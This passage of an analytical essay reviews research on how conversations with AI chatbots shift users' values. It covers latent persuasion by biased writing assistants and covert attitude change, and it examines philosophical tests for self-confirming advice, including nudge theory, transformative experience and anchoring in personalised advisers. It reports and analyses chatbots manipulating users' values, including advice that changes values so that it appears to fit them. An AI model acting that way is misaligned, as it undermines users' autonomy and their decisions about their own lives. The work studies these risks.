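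Researchers have produced changes of about this size when deliberately trying to change people's values. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 such experiments, which Rahman and colleagues summarise as having small to medium effects. But those experiments typically named a value and asked people to think about it, whereas the instructions to the three models named no value.

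Self-Enhancement accounts for more than half of the change. Most of the apparent fall in Self-Transcendence scores comes from how the researchers calculated them. They subtracted each person's average rating from that person's scores, and average ratings rose, so values that people rated much as before seemed to drop. The subtraction does not affect the personal focus score, because it lowers both halves of the formula equally. Participants rated achievement and power higher than before but did not report caring much less about other people.

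By the end of the third round, the gap between the AI groups and the control group was between −0.06 and +0.08 points, too small to distinguish from zero. About a third of the gap had closed because the control group was drifting towards personal focus. The rest closed because the AI groups fell back by 0.20 to 0.27 points over one new dilemma and about six minutes.

Participants also rated the AI on seven measures, including how likeable, intelligent and trustworthy it seemed. Together these ratings explained 7.5 percent of the variation in how far people shifted, which was not statistically significant. A study of 150 people could have missed a weak link, but finding an AI system unimpressive is not a sign that it hasn't changed your values.

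The participants' values shifted in the same direction, but their rankings of those values did not become detectably more alike. A person who cared far more about family than career before the conversation probably still cared more about family afterwards, but by a smaller margin.

### AI systems with a side to take

Recommender systems raised a simpler version of this problem. In 2003, Dan Cosley and colleagues asked users of the film site MovieLens to re-rate films while showing them predicted ratings. The new ratings moved towards the predictions, even when the researchers had altered the predictions. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) found a similar effect on people's ratings of a television programme they had just watched. An AI's answer can also influence judgments that have little to do with taste. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual,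 emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad. Participants changed their answer in about 33 percent of the cases where an AI disagreed and in 0.3 percent of those where it agreed.

Unlike a predicted rating, a language model can supply arguments. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested sentences from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly set to favour one side. People who saw the suggestions were more likely to favour that side, both in their posts and in a later survey. Jakesch and colleagues call this *latent persuasion*, in which a model that produces one view more often makes that view easier to write down, whether or not anyone intends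 to persuade.

When a participant argued strongly against the view GPT-3 had been instructed to support, the model started to continue the participant's argument, so the researchers had to reinsert their instruction before the participant's latest sentence. An assistant without such instructions may be more likely to reinforce whatever opinion the user has already typed. The person with the job offer could get a different conversation depending on whether they begin with "I'm excited about this job" or "I'm dreading telling my partner".

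Four members of that team took part in a larger follow-up. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total and again found that attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that participants in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing and shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The suggestions influenced them more than a plain list of the same arguments did. In the second experiment, the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could track how each person's opinion changed. Most participants thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Warning them about its bias, before or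 after they wrote, made no difference.

A warning may still change how much of an AI's text people use. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, showed people in India and the United States a chart of values that the researchers attributed to an AI writing assistant. The AI's share of their essays fell by 20 percent on average. But the researchers did not measure whether people's attitudes changed. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' first experiment, attitudes shifted even among writers who accepted none of the AI's suggestions.

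Chatbots can also change people's views by connecting the same facts to a different value. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people discuss US defence spending with one of three chatbots. One argued for cuts and another for increases, both by appealing to careful use of public money, and the third tried to stay neutral. On an eight-point scale, support for spending fell by 0.44 points after the case for cuts, rose by 0.18 after the case for increases, and fell by 0.25 with the neutral chatbot. The change in the neutral group was not statistically significant once Wise and colleagues allowed for the number of tests they ran, although Rahman and colleagues cite it as evidence that a neutral model can move preferences.

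Wise and colleagues also suggest that an appeal can backfire when it clashes with a person's politics, but their evidence for this is weak. Of the 35 conservatives who heard the case for cuts, 12 favoured higher spending, compared with 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot.

The longest-lasting effect comes from a small experiment in Hong Kong. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and then to have a five-minute chat with a chatbot. For half of the acts, the chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 on the nine-point scale and raise those below 5. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the chat and to 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness,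 the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues checked for this using the other half of the acts, for which the chats were about unrelated subjects. High and low ratings of those acts barely moved within the session, so the persuasive chats probably did cause the immediate change. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings of those acts also fell, so the lasting effect is less certain than the immediate one.

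Ratings also stayed the same immediately after the unrelated chats, but these covered questions such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs, so they do not show what effect a balanced discussion of the manager and the relative would have had. Rahman and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing that, and people in it did shift.

### How a conversation changes what counts

An AI system that recommends nothing still chooses what to write, and that choice can change *w*, the weight on achievement in the earlier example, without changing the person's options or the facts.

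One way an AI system can do this is by choosing which considerations to raise. Teng and colleagues' chatbot relied heavily on this, mostly by asking questions. To make someone stricter, it brought up foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and the duties that come with a role. To make them more lenient, it brought up motives, pressure and whether the damage could be repaired. With the job offer, a system might ask "where could this job lead in five years?" or "what would your partner be giving up?". Both questions are fair, and either could help, because people forget many of their own objectives when nobody prompts them. But a system that asks only one of them is pushing the person toward one choice, even if everything it writes is true.

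A reply can also mention both sides but give four paragraphs to the career and one line to the partner. Rahman and colleagues cite unequal emphasis as a reason apparent balance can mislead, but their results offer little direct evidence about it. People who received more words from a model did not shift further, but total word count is a poor guide to how a model divides its words between career and relationship.

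The order in which considerations come up could also matter, as query theory predicts. None of these AI experiments varied that order, so the evidence for its effect still comes from older studies of mugs and default options.

Finally, people reuse an AI's wording. Rahman and colleagues compared each participant's advice with what the model had written to them, and with what the same model had written to somebody else about the same dilemma. Word overlap was five to seven percentage points higher with the participant's own conversation. The longest shared run averaged fewer than two words, not counting common ones such as "the", so participants were not copying passages. Reused wording might affect values through what psychologists call "saying is believing". E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes (1978) found that people who adapt a description of someone to suit their audience later judge that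 person in line with what they said. Someone who picks up the phrase "a chance to grow" from a chatbot and uses it to explain the job to their partner may become more convinced of it by saying it.

There is only weak evidence, though, that people must reuse the assistant's words for their views to shift. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, how much people reused did not explain whose views shifted. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' first experiment, roughly 30 percent of those with the assistant accepted none of its words, and the shift also appeared among them. Williams-Ceci has suggested several possible explanations, including that people infer their opinions from what they have written, or that one side's arguments are fresher in their minds, which would affect even people who reused none of the assistant's words.

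### Someone else's dilemma

Participants in Rahman and colleagues' experiment were advising strangers and would not have to live with the result. People advising others tend to focus on ideals and pay less attention to practicalities. Talking to the AI may have partly corrected for this by making participants take the stranger's career more seriously. Someone making their own decision might be harder to sway, because they know their partner and may have been thinking about the offer for weeks. But they might also talk to the AI for much longer and tell it much more, which could make them easier to sway. The experiment cannot show which of these differences would matter more.

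The study also cannot show that anyone's decision changed. The researchers did not score whether participants told the stranger to accept or decline, and the values are self-reported. Participants completed the questionnaire after writing their advice, so what they wrote may have caused part of the shift. The lack of data on decisions is probably the most important gap in the evidence for a standard that judges reliance by the option a person chooses.

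Another difficulty is that everyone, including the control group, read AI-written text in the second round, so the experiment compares a conversation with a short reading. The second round also took about 3.7 minutes longer for those who had the conversation, and no group talked to a friend or spent the same time thinking alone. Perhaps any long discussion of someone's career prospects makes people rate ambition higher, in which case talking to a person would have had a similar effect.

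Rahman and colleagues suggest that participants moved towards personal focus because commercial models tend to reflect the priorities of Western, individualistic societies. This would explain why three companies' models had similar effects. But the models also had the same instructions and discussed the same dilemmas, which could also explain the similarity, and the experiment did not test what caused the shared direction. The shift could be smaller or go the other way in cultures or decisions where the models respond differently.

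### New values, or old ones brought to mind?

Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's long-term ranking of values, which normally changes over years, from the values that are active in a particular judgment. They do not conclude that ten minutes with a chatbot changes what people care about in life. Values influence a choice when something brings them to mind, and the effect of a reminder weakens with time. They compare this to a compass needle that swings when someone holds a magnet nearby and swings back when the magnet is taken away.

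The quick return to earlier scores fits this account, as does the evidence that broad values hold fairly steady for years. But participants moved straight on to a new dilemma, which may have replaced the active values before they had time to fade. Someone who spends an evening rereading a conversation about their own job offer could keep the same values active much longer. Short exercises can also have lasting effects. Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv (2014) designed a 30-minute exercise to make people care more about others, and still detected the change four weeks later.

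The two-week effect that Teng and colleagues found does not necessarily contradict this. Despite their paper's title, they measured judgments of particular cases and asked about the same cases again at the end. Participants could have kept their new opinion of the manager without changing how much they valued fairness in general. In the terms used here, such an opinion is closer to a lasting preference than to a lasting value.

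A conversation might make achievement feel more important to the person with the job offer for an hour, long enough for them to conclude "I should go". They could still hold that conclusion after the feeling has faded.

Even a brief shift matters if the person decides while it lasts. Suppose their weight on achievement is normally 0.55, which in the earlier example favours declining. During the conversation it rises to 0.65, which favours accepting, and they email the employer to say yes. By the next week the weight is back at 0.55, but they have already resigned from their old job. The size of this shift is invented, since nobody knows how to convert questionnaire scores into such a weight.

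In this example, the result of applying the value-consistency standard depends on when someone measures *V*. Relying on advice to accept was appropriate by the values the person had during the conversation, but not by those they had the day before or the week after. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before a conversation or again after a delay, and a person could do something similar by waiting a few days before replying to the employer. Neither would help if the advice had permanently changed the person's values.

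The values someone holds before talking to an AI are not necessarily a better guide than the ones they hold afterward. Other people also influence which values a person focuses on, and the person may have come to the AI straight from an argument with their partner. Someone who had played down their ambition for years to keep the peace at home might later see the conversation as the one time they gave that ambition proper weight.

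## Can advice come to fit a person's values by changing them?

If talking to an AI system can shift what matters to a person, its advice may fit their values afterwards only because it changed those values. Such advice is *self-confirming*. An adviser can give it only to someone who finds the options so nearly equal that the adviser's influence can decide between them. Anyone applying the value-consistency standard in such a case has to choose between the person's values from before the advice, those from after it, or some mixture. Economists and philosophers have tried all of these in debates about nudges and life-changing decisions, and developers of personalised AI advisers now face the same choice.

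### When either recommendation would fit

Suppose money worries are straining the couple's relationship, so that declining the job would do less for it than in the earlier example. Accepting still scores 8 for achievement in the person's career and 3 for closeness to their partner, but declining now scores 4 and 6. If *w* is the weight on achievement, then

accepting = 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*,

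declining = 4*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − 2*w*.

The totals are equal at *w* = 3/7 (about 0.429), and accepting scores higher above that. Suppose the person starts the conversation with a weight of 0.425, and a persuasive AI system can move it by 0.075 in either direction.

| Weight on achievement | Accepting | Declining | Option their values favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.425, before any advice | 5.125 | 5.15 | Declining, very narrowly |
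| 0.50, after advice to accept | 5.5 | 5.0 | Accepting |
| 0.35, after advice to decline | 4.75 | 5.3 | Declining |

By the end, the person's values favour whichever option the system recommended. Someone who compared the advice with those values only at that point would conclude that the person was right to rely on it either way.

The same influence does not change which option scores higher for a person who starts at 0.70. Advice to decline could lower their weight to 0.625, but accepting would still score 6.125 and declining 4.75. Advice to decline therefore fails the value-consistency standard for this person, as intended.

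Write δ for the furthest a conversation can move someone's weight. The adviser can make either recommendation fit when

|*w* − 3/7| < δ,

which means that the person is closer to the tie than the adviser can push them. The size of δ depends on how persuasive the adviser is and on how settled the person is. Imagine two people who both start at 0.40 and have the same conversation. One has never had to weigh a career against a partner, and the conversation can move them by 0.075, which is enough to make either option fit. The other has faced this choice before and moves by 0.02 at most, so only declining can fit. The standard therefore fails by degree, and works better the more settled the person and the weaker the influence.

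An adviser can also change someone's mind without changing their values. The AI system might point out that the partner could keep their current job and work remotely, which could raise the closeness score for accepting from 3 to 5. At a weight of 0.425, accepting would then score 6.275 and declining 5.15. The person has learned something about the options, and the advice fits the values they already had.

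Self-confirming advice only works on people for whom the options are nearly equal. The gap between the two totals is 7 × |*w* − 3/7|, so anyone whom a push of 0.075 can tip would lose at most 0.525 points by their original weights. But the advice could still do more harm than this suggests, because the options are four points apart on achievement and three on closeness. They could lead to very different lives, and the partner has to live with the result as well. An adviser with a stake in the decision, such as a chatbot run by a recruitment firm, could also tip everyone near the tie in the same direction. If people's weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a push of 0.075 towards achievement would change the favoured option for 7.5 percent of them.

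Small pushes might also add up. Four in the same direction would take a person from 0.70 to 0.40, past the tie. There is some reason to doubt that this happens, because the values that shifted after a single neutral conversation had mostly shifted back by the next task. But none of the experiments described so far followed people through months of regular advice.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

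The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein faced a similar problem in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge steers people towards an option without removing the others, for example by enrolling employees in a pension plan that they are free to leave. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". This *"as judged by themselves" test* relies on the person's own judgment, as the value-consistency standard does.

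Sunstein (2017) divides the cases into three categories in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*. The table gives one of his examples of each, with a matching example from the job offer.

| Category | Sunstein's example | With the job offer |
|---|---|---|
| The person already has a clear preference | Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages | The person has decided to accept, and the AI system reminds them of the deadline |
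| The person has a self-control problem and knows it | Ted wants to stop smoking, and graphic pictures on the packets get him to quit | The person has decided to decline but keeps putting off the email, and the system helps them send it |
| The person has no settled preference, or the nudge changes it | Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation, and agrees with whatever his doctor advises | The person's weight is 0.425, and the system can move it |

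The test works well for Luke and Ted, who welcome the help both before and after they get it. It is harder to apply to Thomas, who has a serious illness and is undecided about an operation after reading about it online. His doctor advises him to have it, emphasising how much he could lose without it, and Thomas agrees. Sunstein then imagines a parallel world in which the doctor advises against the operation, emphasising how much Thomas could lose by having it, and Thomas agrees again. In both worlds he thinks he is better off for having taken the advice, so the doctor cannot use his judgment to decide which advice to give.

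Sunstein accepts this. He regards a person's welfare as the real aim, and their own judgment as good but imperfect evidence of it. In a case like Thomas's, he thinks someone has to inquire directly into which choice would make the person's life go better. Thomas's approval is weak evidence, since he would have approved of the opposite advice as well. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, recommends that regulators presume in favour of people's choices about their own lives if those choices are informed and sufficiently free of bias. But requiring Thomas to be well informed doesn't help, because both of his doctors could describe the risks accurately, and he could understand them and still be undecided.

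The test still rules out some options. Another of Sunstein's characters, Gretchen, enjoys high-calorie lunches until her employer puts the salads and fruit where people see them first. She starts eating salad and likes it just as much. If she had disliked it, the new layout would have failed the test. Now suppose the person with the job offer could take another job in the new city, with lower pay and longer hours, that scores 5 for achievement and 2 for closeness. It is worse than the original offer on both values, so no change in *w* could make it the best option, and advice to take it would fail.

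Sunstein himself admits he is somewhat uncomfortable with a test that an adviser can pass by changing people's preferences. He recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, in which the broken hero discovers that he loves Big Brother.

In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, the economist Robert Sugden (2017) doubts that Thomas's approval is stable. He replies that a nudge changes the context in which a person chooses, which can change again, rather than replacing one lasting preference with another. Shortly before his operation, Thomas might look at a medical website that emphasises the opposite risks and wish he had decided differently. To apply the test, someone would have to choose between his judgment in the doctor's office and his judgment after reading the website, and neither judgment provides a basis for that choice. Sugden concludes that Thaler and Sunstein have to fall back on purified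 preferences, the ones an informed person would have without psychological errors, and he does not believe that people have them.

The experiments on AI conversations give some support to both accounts. The brief rise in how people rated ambition looks like Sugden's change of context, while the moral judgments that still differed two weeks later look more like a new preference. The test gives no single answer in either case. If the effect fades, the person may regret what they decided under its influence, and if it lasts, they will be content with whichever option the system recommended.

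### Going by the values from before the advice

One obvious fix is to record the person's values before the conversation and judge the advice by that record, which the AI system cannot change. In the example, the weight would stay at 0.425, so advice to decline would pass and advice to accept would fail.

This repair would also count some welcome changes as failures. Sunstein describes a man called Jonathan who likes talking on the phone while he drives. Vivid warnings persuade him to stop, and he can no longer imagine why anyone would take the risk. By his earlier preference, the warnings made him worse off. Perhaps Jonathan always valued staying alive and only needed reminding, in which case the warnings changed his preference but not his values. But that defence doesn't work for someone who comes to care about something new. The record of their earlier values would count against any conversation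 that helped them do so.

The record may also contain very little. Thomas had no preference before he saw his doctor. The person with the job offer could say how much their career matters, but the answer might depend on how a researcher asked. At 0.425, an error of 0.004 could change the result.

*Agentic preferences* (Fabian and Dold, 2022) looks for a firmer starting point in preferences that people have already tried out. In this account, people have some idea of who they would like to be, act on it, notice how they feel and adjust. A would-be astronaut might keep skipping the gym but love a course in astrochemistry. If missing the gym makes them miserable, they may need a different form of exercise. If it doesn't bother them, they might be happier doing research on the ground. Fabian and Dold argue that preferences formed this way are fairly stable across contexts and not easily swayed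 by framing.

This could help with parts of the job decision. The person may have learned over the years that they like managing people, or that they are lonely without their partner. But it would not show how much loneliness they would accept in order to manage people, which few people have had the chance to learn by trial.

### Going by the values from afterwards

Hindsight is attractive because, a year after moving, the person will know what the job and the city are like, which they can only guess at now. Readers usually take Thaler and Sunstein's test to be a question put to people after the nudge.

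But the move itself could change the person, even if the conversation did not. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it both teaches people something they could not have learned without it and radically changes their point of view, as Villiger explains in the survey *Transformative Experience*. Having a child is the standard example. Moving to another city is usually milder, but Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, cites evidence that people who emigrate tend to adopt some of the values of their new country. Someone who moves to a city full of ambitious colleagues might come to care more about ambition, and so approve of having moved.

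Pettigrew shows how this can mislead. In a case he calls Happy Parent, someone without children prefers to stay that way because they value their friendships, their volunteering and the money they can give away. They also know from talking to parents that if they adopted, they would come to love the child and prefer life as a parent. If the government nudges them into adopting, they will be glad afterwards, so the nudge passes the test. But the government has steered them into something they did not want, knowing that they would come to want it.

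Pettigrew takes the test to be about what someone would say with unlimited time, all the relevant evidence and no errors in their reasoning. Imagining the person judging under these conditions does not help, because the conditions would remove mistakes, and a parent who loves their child has not made one.

People use the same reasoning on themselves. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with a case in which it seems to work. She is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema, realises that she would be glad the next day to have worked, and concludes that she should. Her next example is close to the job offer. Someone is choosing between a highly paid job with eighty-hour weeks and a lower-paid job that leaves more time for their family. They realise they would be glad to have chosen the second, and this seems a good way to find out which job to take.

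The reasoning fails if the later gladness would be a mistake. Harman imagines a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices and feel happy about them. Nobody would take such a drug on the grounds that they would be glad of it later. The reasoning can also fail when the later gladness is reasonable. A person who likes challenging authority might predict that joining the army would make them tougher and more respectful, and that they would then value those traits. Harman argues that this prediction is not a good reason to join.

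Harman traces the appeal of such arguments to a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. Roughly, if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference in the future, and does not expect to be a worse judge by then, they should have it now. A similar principle for beliefs has some plausibility, since a better-informed future self is a kind of expert. Harman rejects the principle for desires because a person can reasonably prefer a trait that has shaped who they are, even if they would have been better off without it.

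The example of the two jobs seems to differ from the army example in why the person would be glad. Imagining evenings with their family may remind someone how much those evenings already matter to them, whereas the recruit would be glad because of values they do not have yet. An AI system that invites the person to picture themselves a year after the move could be reminding them of values they already hold or leading them to form new ones, and the person may find it hard to tell which.

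Harman also points out that people can often predict they will be glad whichever way they choose. The same reasoning would then support both doing something and not doing it. So people without persuasive doctors can face Thomas's problem too.

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, studies cases in which one person decides for another and thinks "you'll be glad I did it". One is a supposedly true story about a member of the Fratellini family of clowns, whose father broke his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. As an old man, the clown blessed his father for it. The father had considered only the future in which his son became a clown. Howard thinks later attitudes can help to justify a decision, but only if whoever makes it also considers the attitudes the person would have had if the decision had gone differently.

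This comparison is useful when the person would be content in only one of the futures. If the person with the job offer would be content after moving but would regret staying for years, they have a reason to move. At a weight of 0.425, however, they would approve of moving by 5.5 to 5.0 after being advised to move, and of staying by 5.3 to 4.75 after being advised to stay, so comparing the two futures exposes the problem but doesn't solve it.

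Asking people who have already moved is less helpful than it sounds, for similar reasons. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on what others report about it. She also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they may confuse being glad that their children exist with having made a good choice. Someone who moved for a job and met their closest friends in the new city could easily make the same mistake.

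Judging advice by the values people have afterwards also gives advisers a reason to change those values. Fabian and Dold object that after-the-fact approval permits manipulation, and give the example of cafeterias that switch to smaller plates. Customers may be just as satisfied, but nobody has shown that they were wrong about how much they wanted to eat, and the smaller plates could be biasing them. The same worry applies to the AI recommender systems described in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), which would be trained to optimise for users' long-term endorsement and considered values instead of short-term engagement. These would probably be better than systems that maximise clicks. But if developers measure endorsement only after people have used the system, training can favour a system that changes what its users endorse over one that learns what they already value.

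Sunstein now accepts that his test has no single answer for transformative decisions of this kind, because people might be happy with their choices either way (Paul and Sunstein 2025, *As Judged by Themselves*). He and Paul think comparing people's welfare directly might settle the matter, but acknowledge that this raises serious questions about incommensurability, the lack of a common scale for comparing different goods. The person deciding between their career and their partner already has that problem, so advice to choose whichever life contains more welfare would help them little.

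### Asking both before and after

Pettigrew next considers a test on which a nudge is acceptable only if the person would approve of it both before and afterwards. This correctly rules out the nudge in the case of Happy Parent, who would have objected beforehand. In the job example, the test would allow advice to decline, which the person would approve of at both times, but not advice to accept, which they would approve of only after the conversation. But the test then favours whichever option the person leaned towards at the start, even when their lean was as slight as 5.15 to 5.125.

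Pettigrew has another reason for rejecting it, which he illustrates with a second case, Unhappy Parent. This person would like to have a child slightly more than they would like to stay child-free, and would enjoy either life. If they became a parent, they would still prefer that to being child-free, but would place a very low value on both. Pettigrew gives the two cases these numbers:

| When the person judges | Happy Parent: child-free | Happy Parent: parent | Unhappy Parent: child-free | Unhappy Parent: parent |
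|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 12 | 8 | 120 | 128 |
| Later, if they adopt | 4 | 128 | 8 | 12 |
| Later, if they do not | 12 | 8 | 120 | 128 |

Unhappy Parent now prefers being a parent, by 128 to 120, and would still prefer it after adopting, by 12 to 8. A nudge towards adoption therefore passes the both-times test. But it would lead them to a life they value at 12, when they could have had one they value at 120, with slight regret. The test doesn't detect this because it only compares the options with each other at each time, without measuring how much the person values the life they end up with.

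Pettigrew's alternative treats a person as a series of selves at different times, and the one who chooses as acting for all of them. Each self has its own *local utilities*, which measure how much it values each possible life. The chooser combines these into *global utilities*. With just two selves, if β is the weight on the later one, the global utility of an option is

(1 − β) × its value to the person now + β × its value to the person they would become by choosing it.

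Suppose the present self has a weight of 3/4 and the later self 1/4. Then:

| | Parent | Child-free |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 | 12 |
| Unhappy Parent | ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 | 120 |

Pettigrew would still apply the test at both times, but would use the person's global utilities at each. On this version, nudging Unhappy Parent to adopt is wrong. Nudging Happy Parent, the case that first seemed to discredit the test, is acceptable because the person now gives some weight to the parent they would become.

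The method can also break the deadlock over the job. Assume that the person's weight on achievement would settle at 0.50 if the AI system persuaded them to accept, and at 0.35 if it persuaded them to decline. The global utilities are then

accepting = 5.125(1 − β) + 5.5β = 5.125 + 0.375β,

declining = 5.15(1 − β) + 5.3β = 5.15 + 0.15β.

Accepting and declining have equal value when β, the weight a person gives their later self, is 1/9. The person should accept if β is higher than that and decline if it is lower. At Pettigrew's weight of 1/4, accepting has a value of about 5.22, compared with 5.19 for declining.

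This moves much of the difficulty from one weight to another, because the answer now depends on β as well as *w*. Pettigrew leaves people free to choose β within limits. They normally owe each of their selves some weight, though they owe none to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. They may owe more to a future self whom the decision affects especially strongly, or to a past self who made sacrifices for them. They may also give less weight to a future self in whom they barely recognise themselves.

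An outsider has to find out how much weight people have chosen to give their future selves. Pettigrew suggests listening to what people say about those selves, looking at their past choices, and comparing both with what other people say and do. He notes that ordinary nudges already require this knowledge. Whether it is right to nudge someone to raise their pension contribution from £140 to £200 a month depends on how much weight they give to themselves in retirement, and many people have never thought about that.

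The person with the job offer may not have set β either. Pettigrew thinks an influence can still be legitimate if there is strong evidence of how they would set it on reflection, which can include evidence about similar people. Without such evidence, he thinks governments should keep out, because nobody with so much power over people's lives should shape what those people want, just as a government should not put party propaganda in schools. He does not object that the person would lose their autonomy, since they may fully endorse their new aims on reflection.

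Without a limit of this kind, adding up utilities could favor very strong influence. In Happy Parent, the later self is so enthusiastic that a weight of just over 1/30 is enough to justify adopting. If an adviser could make people ecstatic about whatever it recommended, its advice would be justified by this method even if they gave their later selves hardly any weight. Pettigrew writes about governments, but he extends the objection to any actor with very significant power over someone's life. A company whose AI system advises large numbers of people about their jobs and relationships may well have that kind of power, more so than a friend who gives the same advice.

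### Should a personalised adviser follow the user's changing aims?

Developers of an AI adviser that talks to the same person for years have to decide which of the user's past and present statements it should act on. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the *Anchoring Problem*. The adviser can "chase the horizon" by adjusting to the user's current values, or "drop anchor" by holding to the values the user started with.

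Lang imagines an adviser that builds two models of its user from interviews, questionnaires and perhaps their behaviour online. One represents the user as they are, and the other the person they would like to become. The adviser then recommends whatever it predicts will bring the first closer to the second. Suppose a user who aspires to be vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The adviser reminds them of their aim, and they reply that they do not see themselves that way. Lang lists three possible explanations:

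1. **The model was wrong.** The user never had this aim, or the adviser misunderstood it.
2. **The user has changed.** They did have the aim, and have given it up.
3. **The user is making an excuse.** They still have the aim, but are denying it because it is hard to live up to, or because they do not know themselves well.

A user who says they "have never" wanted this is probably describing a faulty model, while one who says they "no longer" want it is probably describing a change. It is hard to tell a real change from an excuse because the two can sound identical.

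The person with the job offer could put an adviser in the same position. In January they tell it they want to be a more attentive partner. When the offer arrives in June, the adviser mentions this aim, and they reply that it matters less to them now. If the adviser drops anchor, it will treat their weight on achievement as 0.425 and recommend declining. If it chases the horizon, it will use 0.50 and recommend accepting.

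Lang rejects both as general policies, because a fixed anchor would prevent people from growing and complete deference would indulge every passing mood. He proposes *co-reasoning*, in which the adviser and user discuss whether the user has really changed, and each owes the other reasons. The adviser might ask what changed, how the user felt when it brought up the old aim, and whether they had ever found an aim too demanding and managed it anyway. Feeling that they had betrayed themselves would suggest that the change is an excuse, while feeling estranged from the old aim would suggest that it is real. The more abrupt, important and poorly explained the change, the more justification the adviser should ask for before accepting it. If the answer remains unclear, the adviser should leave its models as they are for now.

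This is a sensible way to deal with excuses, but it works less well for self-confirming advice. Lang's list of explanations has no separate category for a user who changed because of the adviser. Such a person would truthfully report that they no longer hold the old aim, and the adviser would record a genuine change. They could probably also give good reasons, having heard plenty from the adviser. And because Lang asks for less justification when a change is small, a slow drift over many conversations would attract little scrutiny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes love as changing people gradually in this way. Neither having coffee with someone nor having dinner with them afterwards is transformative, but a person can still end up transformed.

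Lang discusses the adviser's influence as the *interference problem*. He accepts that a user might believe a false claim about themselves because it came from a machine, and then make it true by acting on it. The risk is greatest for people who consult the adviser constantly, or who are impressionable or isolated. He suggests letting users decide how strongly the adviser may influence them, with a cautious default in which it uses only text and states facts in ways that bias the user as little as possible. He points out that advertisers, political campaigns, friends and family already influence people's values, often without their consent. But the default may not be cautious enough, because people's values shifted even when researchers instructed AI systems to recommend nothing.

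The philosopher Matthieu Queloz thinks Lang underestimates the imbalance of power. *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (Queloz, 2025) argues that preventing domination should take priority over helping people fulfil their aspirations. Queloz imagines a user who disowns a value, and an adviser that can always reply that the user felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. The adviser may be wrong, but its perfect memory will make it hard to argue with. An adviser that holds people to their old values can therefore influence them as much as one that encourages new ones.

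Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that strong evidence should be hard to resist, wherever it comes from. If 30 friends and relatives all remembered the user feeling differently, or if the user found the same pattern in years of their own diaries, the user would be right to take it seriously. To guard against manipulation by outsiders, he would build the adviser to learn only from its user, although he concedes that it would be hard to verify that a company had done so.

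The comparison with friends and diaries holds only if the adviser did not help produce the evidence. Thirty friends have separate memories of the user, but an adviser's 132 entries may all come from conversations it took part in. If it kept asking about the relationship, the user will have kept talking about it. Past statements also show what the user used to value. In June, the person with the job offer can agree that in January they wanted to be a more attentive partner and still ask whether that should bind them.

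Developers could at least make this easier to judge by keeping a dated record of what the user said about a subject before the adviser first raised it, along with the question that prompted each statement. The user could then see whether they began to give achievement more weight before or after the conversations about their career. If it was after, they would have reason to suspect the adviser's influence, but would still have to decide whether the adviser had misled them or taught them something.

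## How do studies of AI advice decide what a user's own values are?

To check whether advice fits a user's values, researchers first have to find out what those values are. Three studies published in 2026 do this in different ways. In one, people fill out a questionnaire before they see any advice. In another, researchers look for signs of people's values in conversations. In the third, people report afterwards whether an AI system seemed to share their values.

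| Method | Where the values come from | When | What counts as a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The person's answers about what they are like | Before the advice | The adviser recommends the option linked to the person's lower-scoring value |
| Transcript | What the person writes in the conversation | During the advice | The AI system adds a value the person has not endorsed, or the person expresses regret |
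| Rating of fit | The person's impression, with no separate record of their values | After the advice | A low rating, although no particular score marks the boundary |

### A questionnaire before the advice

Park and colleagues based each participant's value profile on a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. In each of eight dilemmas between two values, they treated the option linked to the participant's higher-scoring value as the one that matched the participant's values.

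Three chatbots then replied to each dilemma. One recommended the option the participant favoured and gave reasons based on their higher-scoring value. Another recommended the same option but gave reasons based on the other value. The third gave reasons based on the participant's higher-scoring value but recommended the opposite option.

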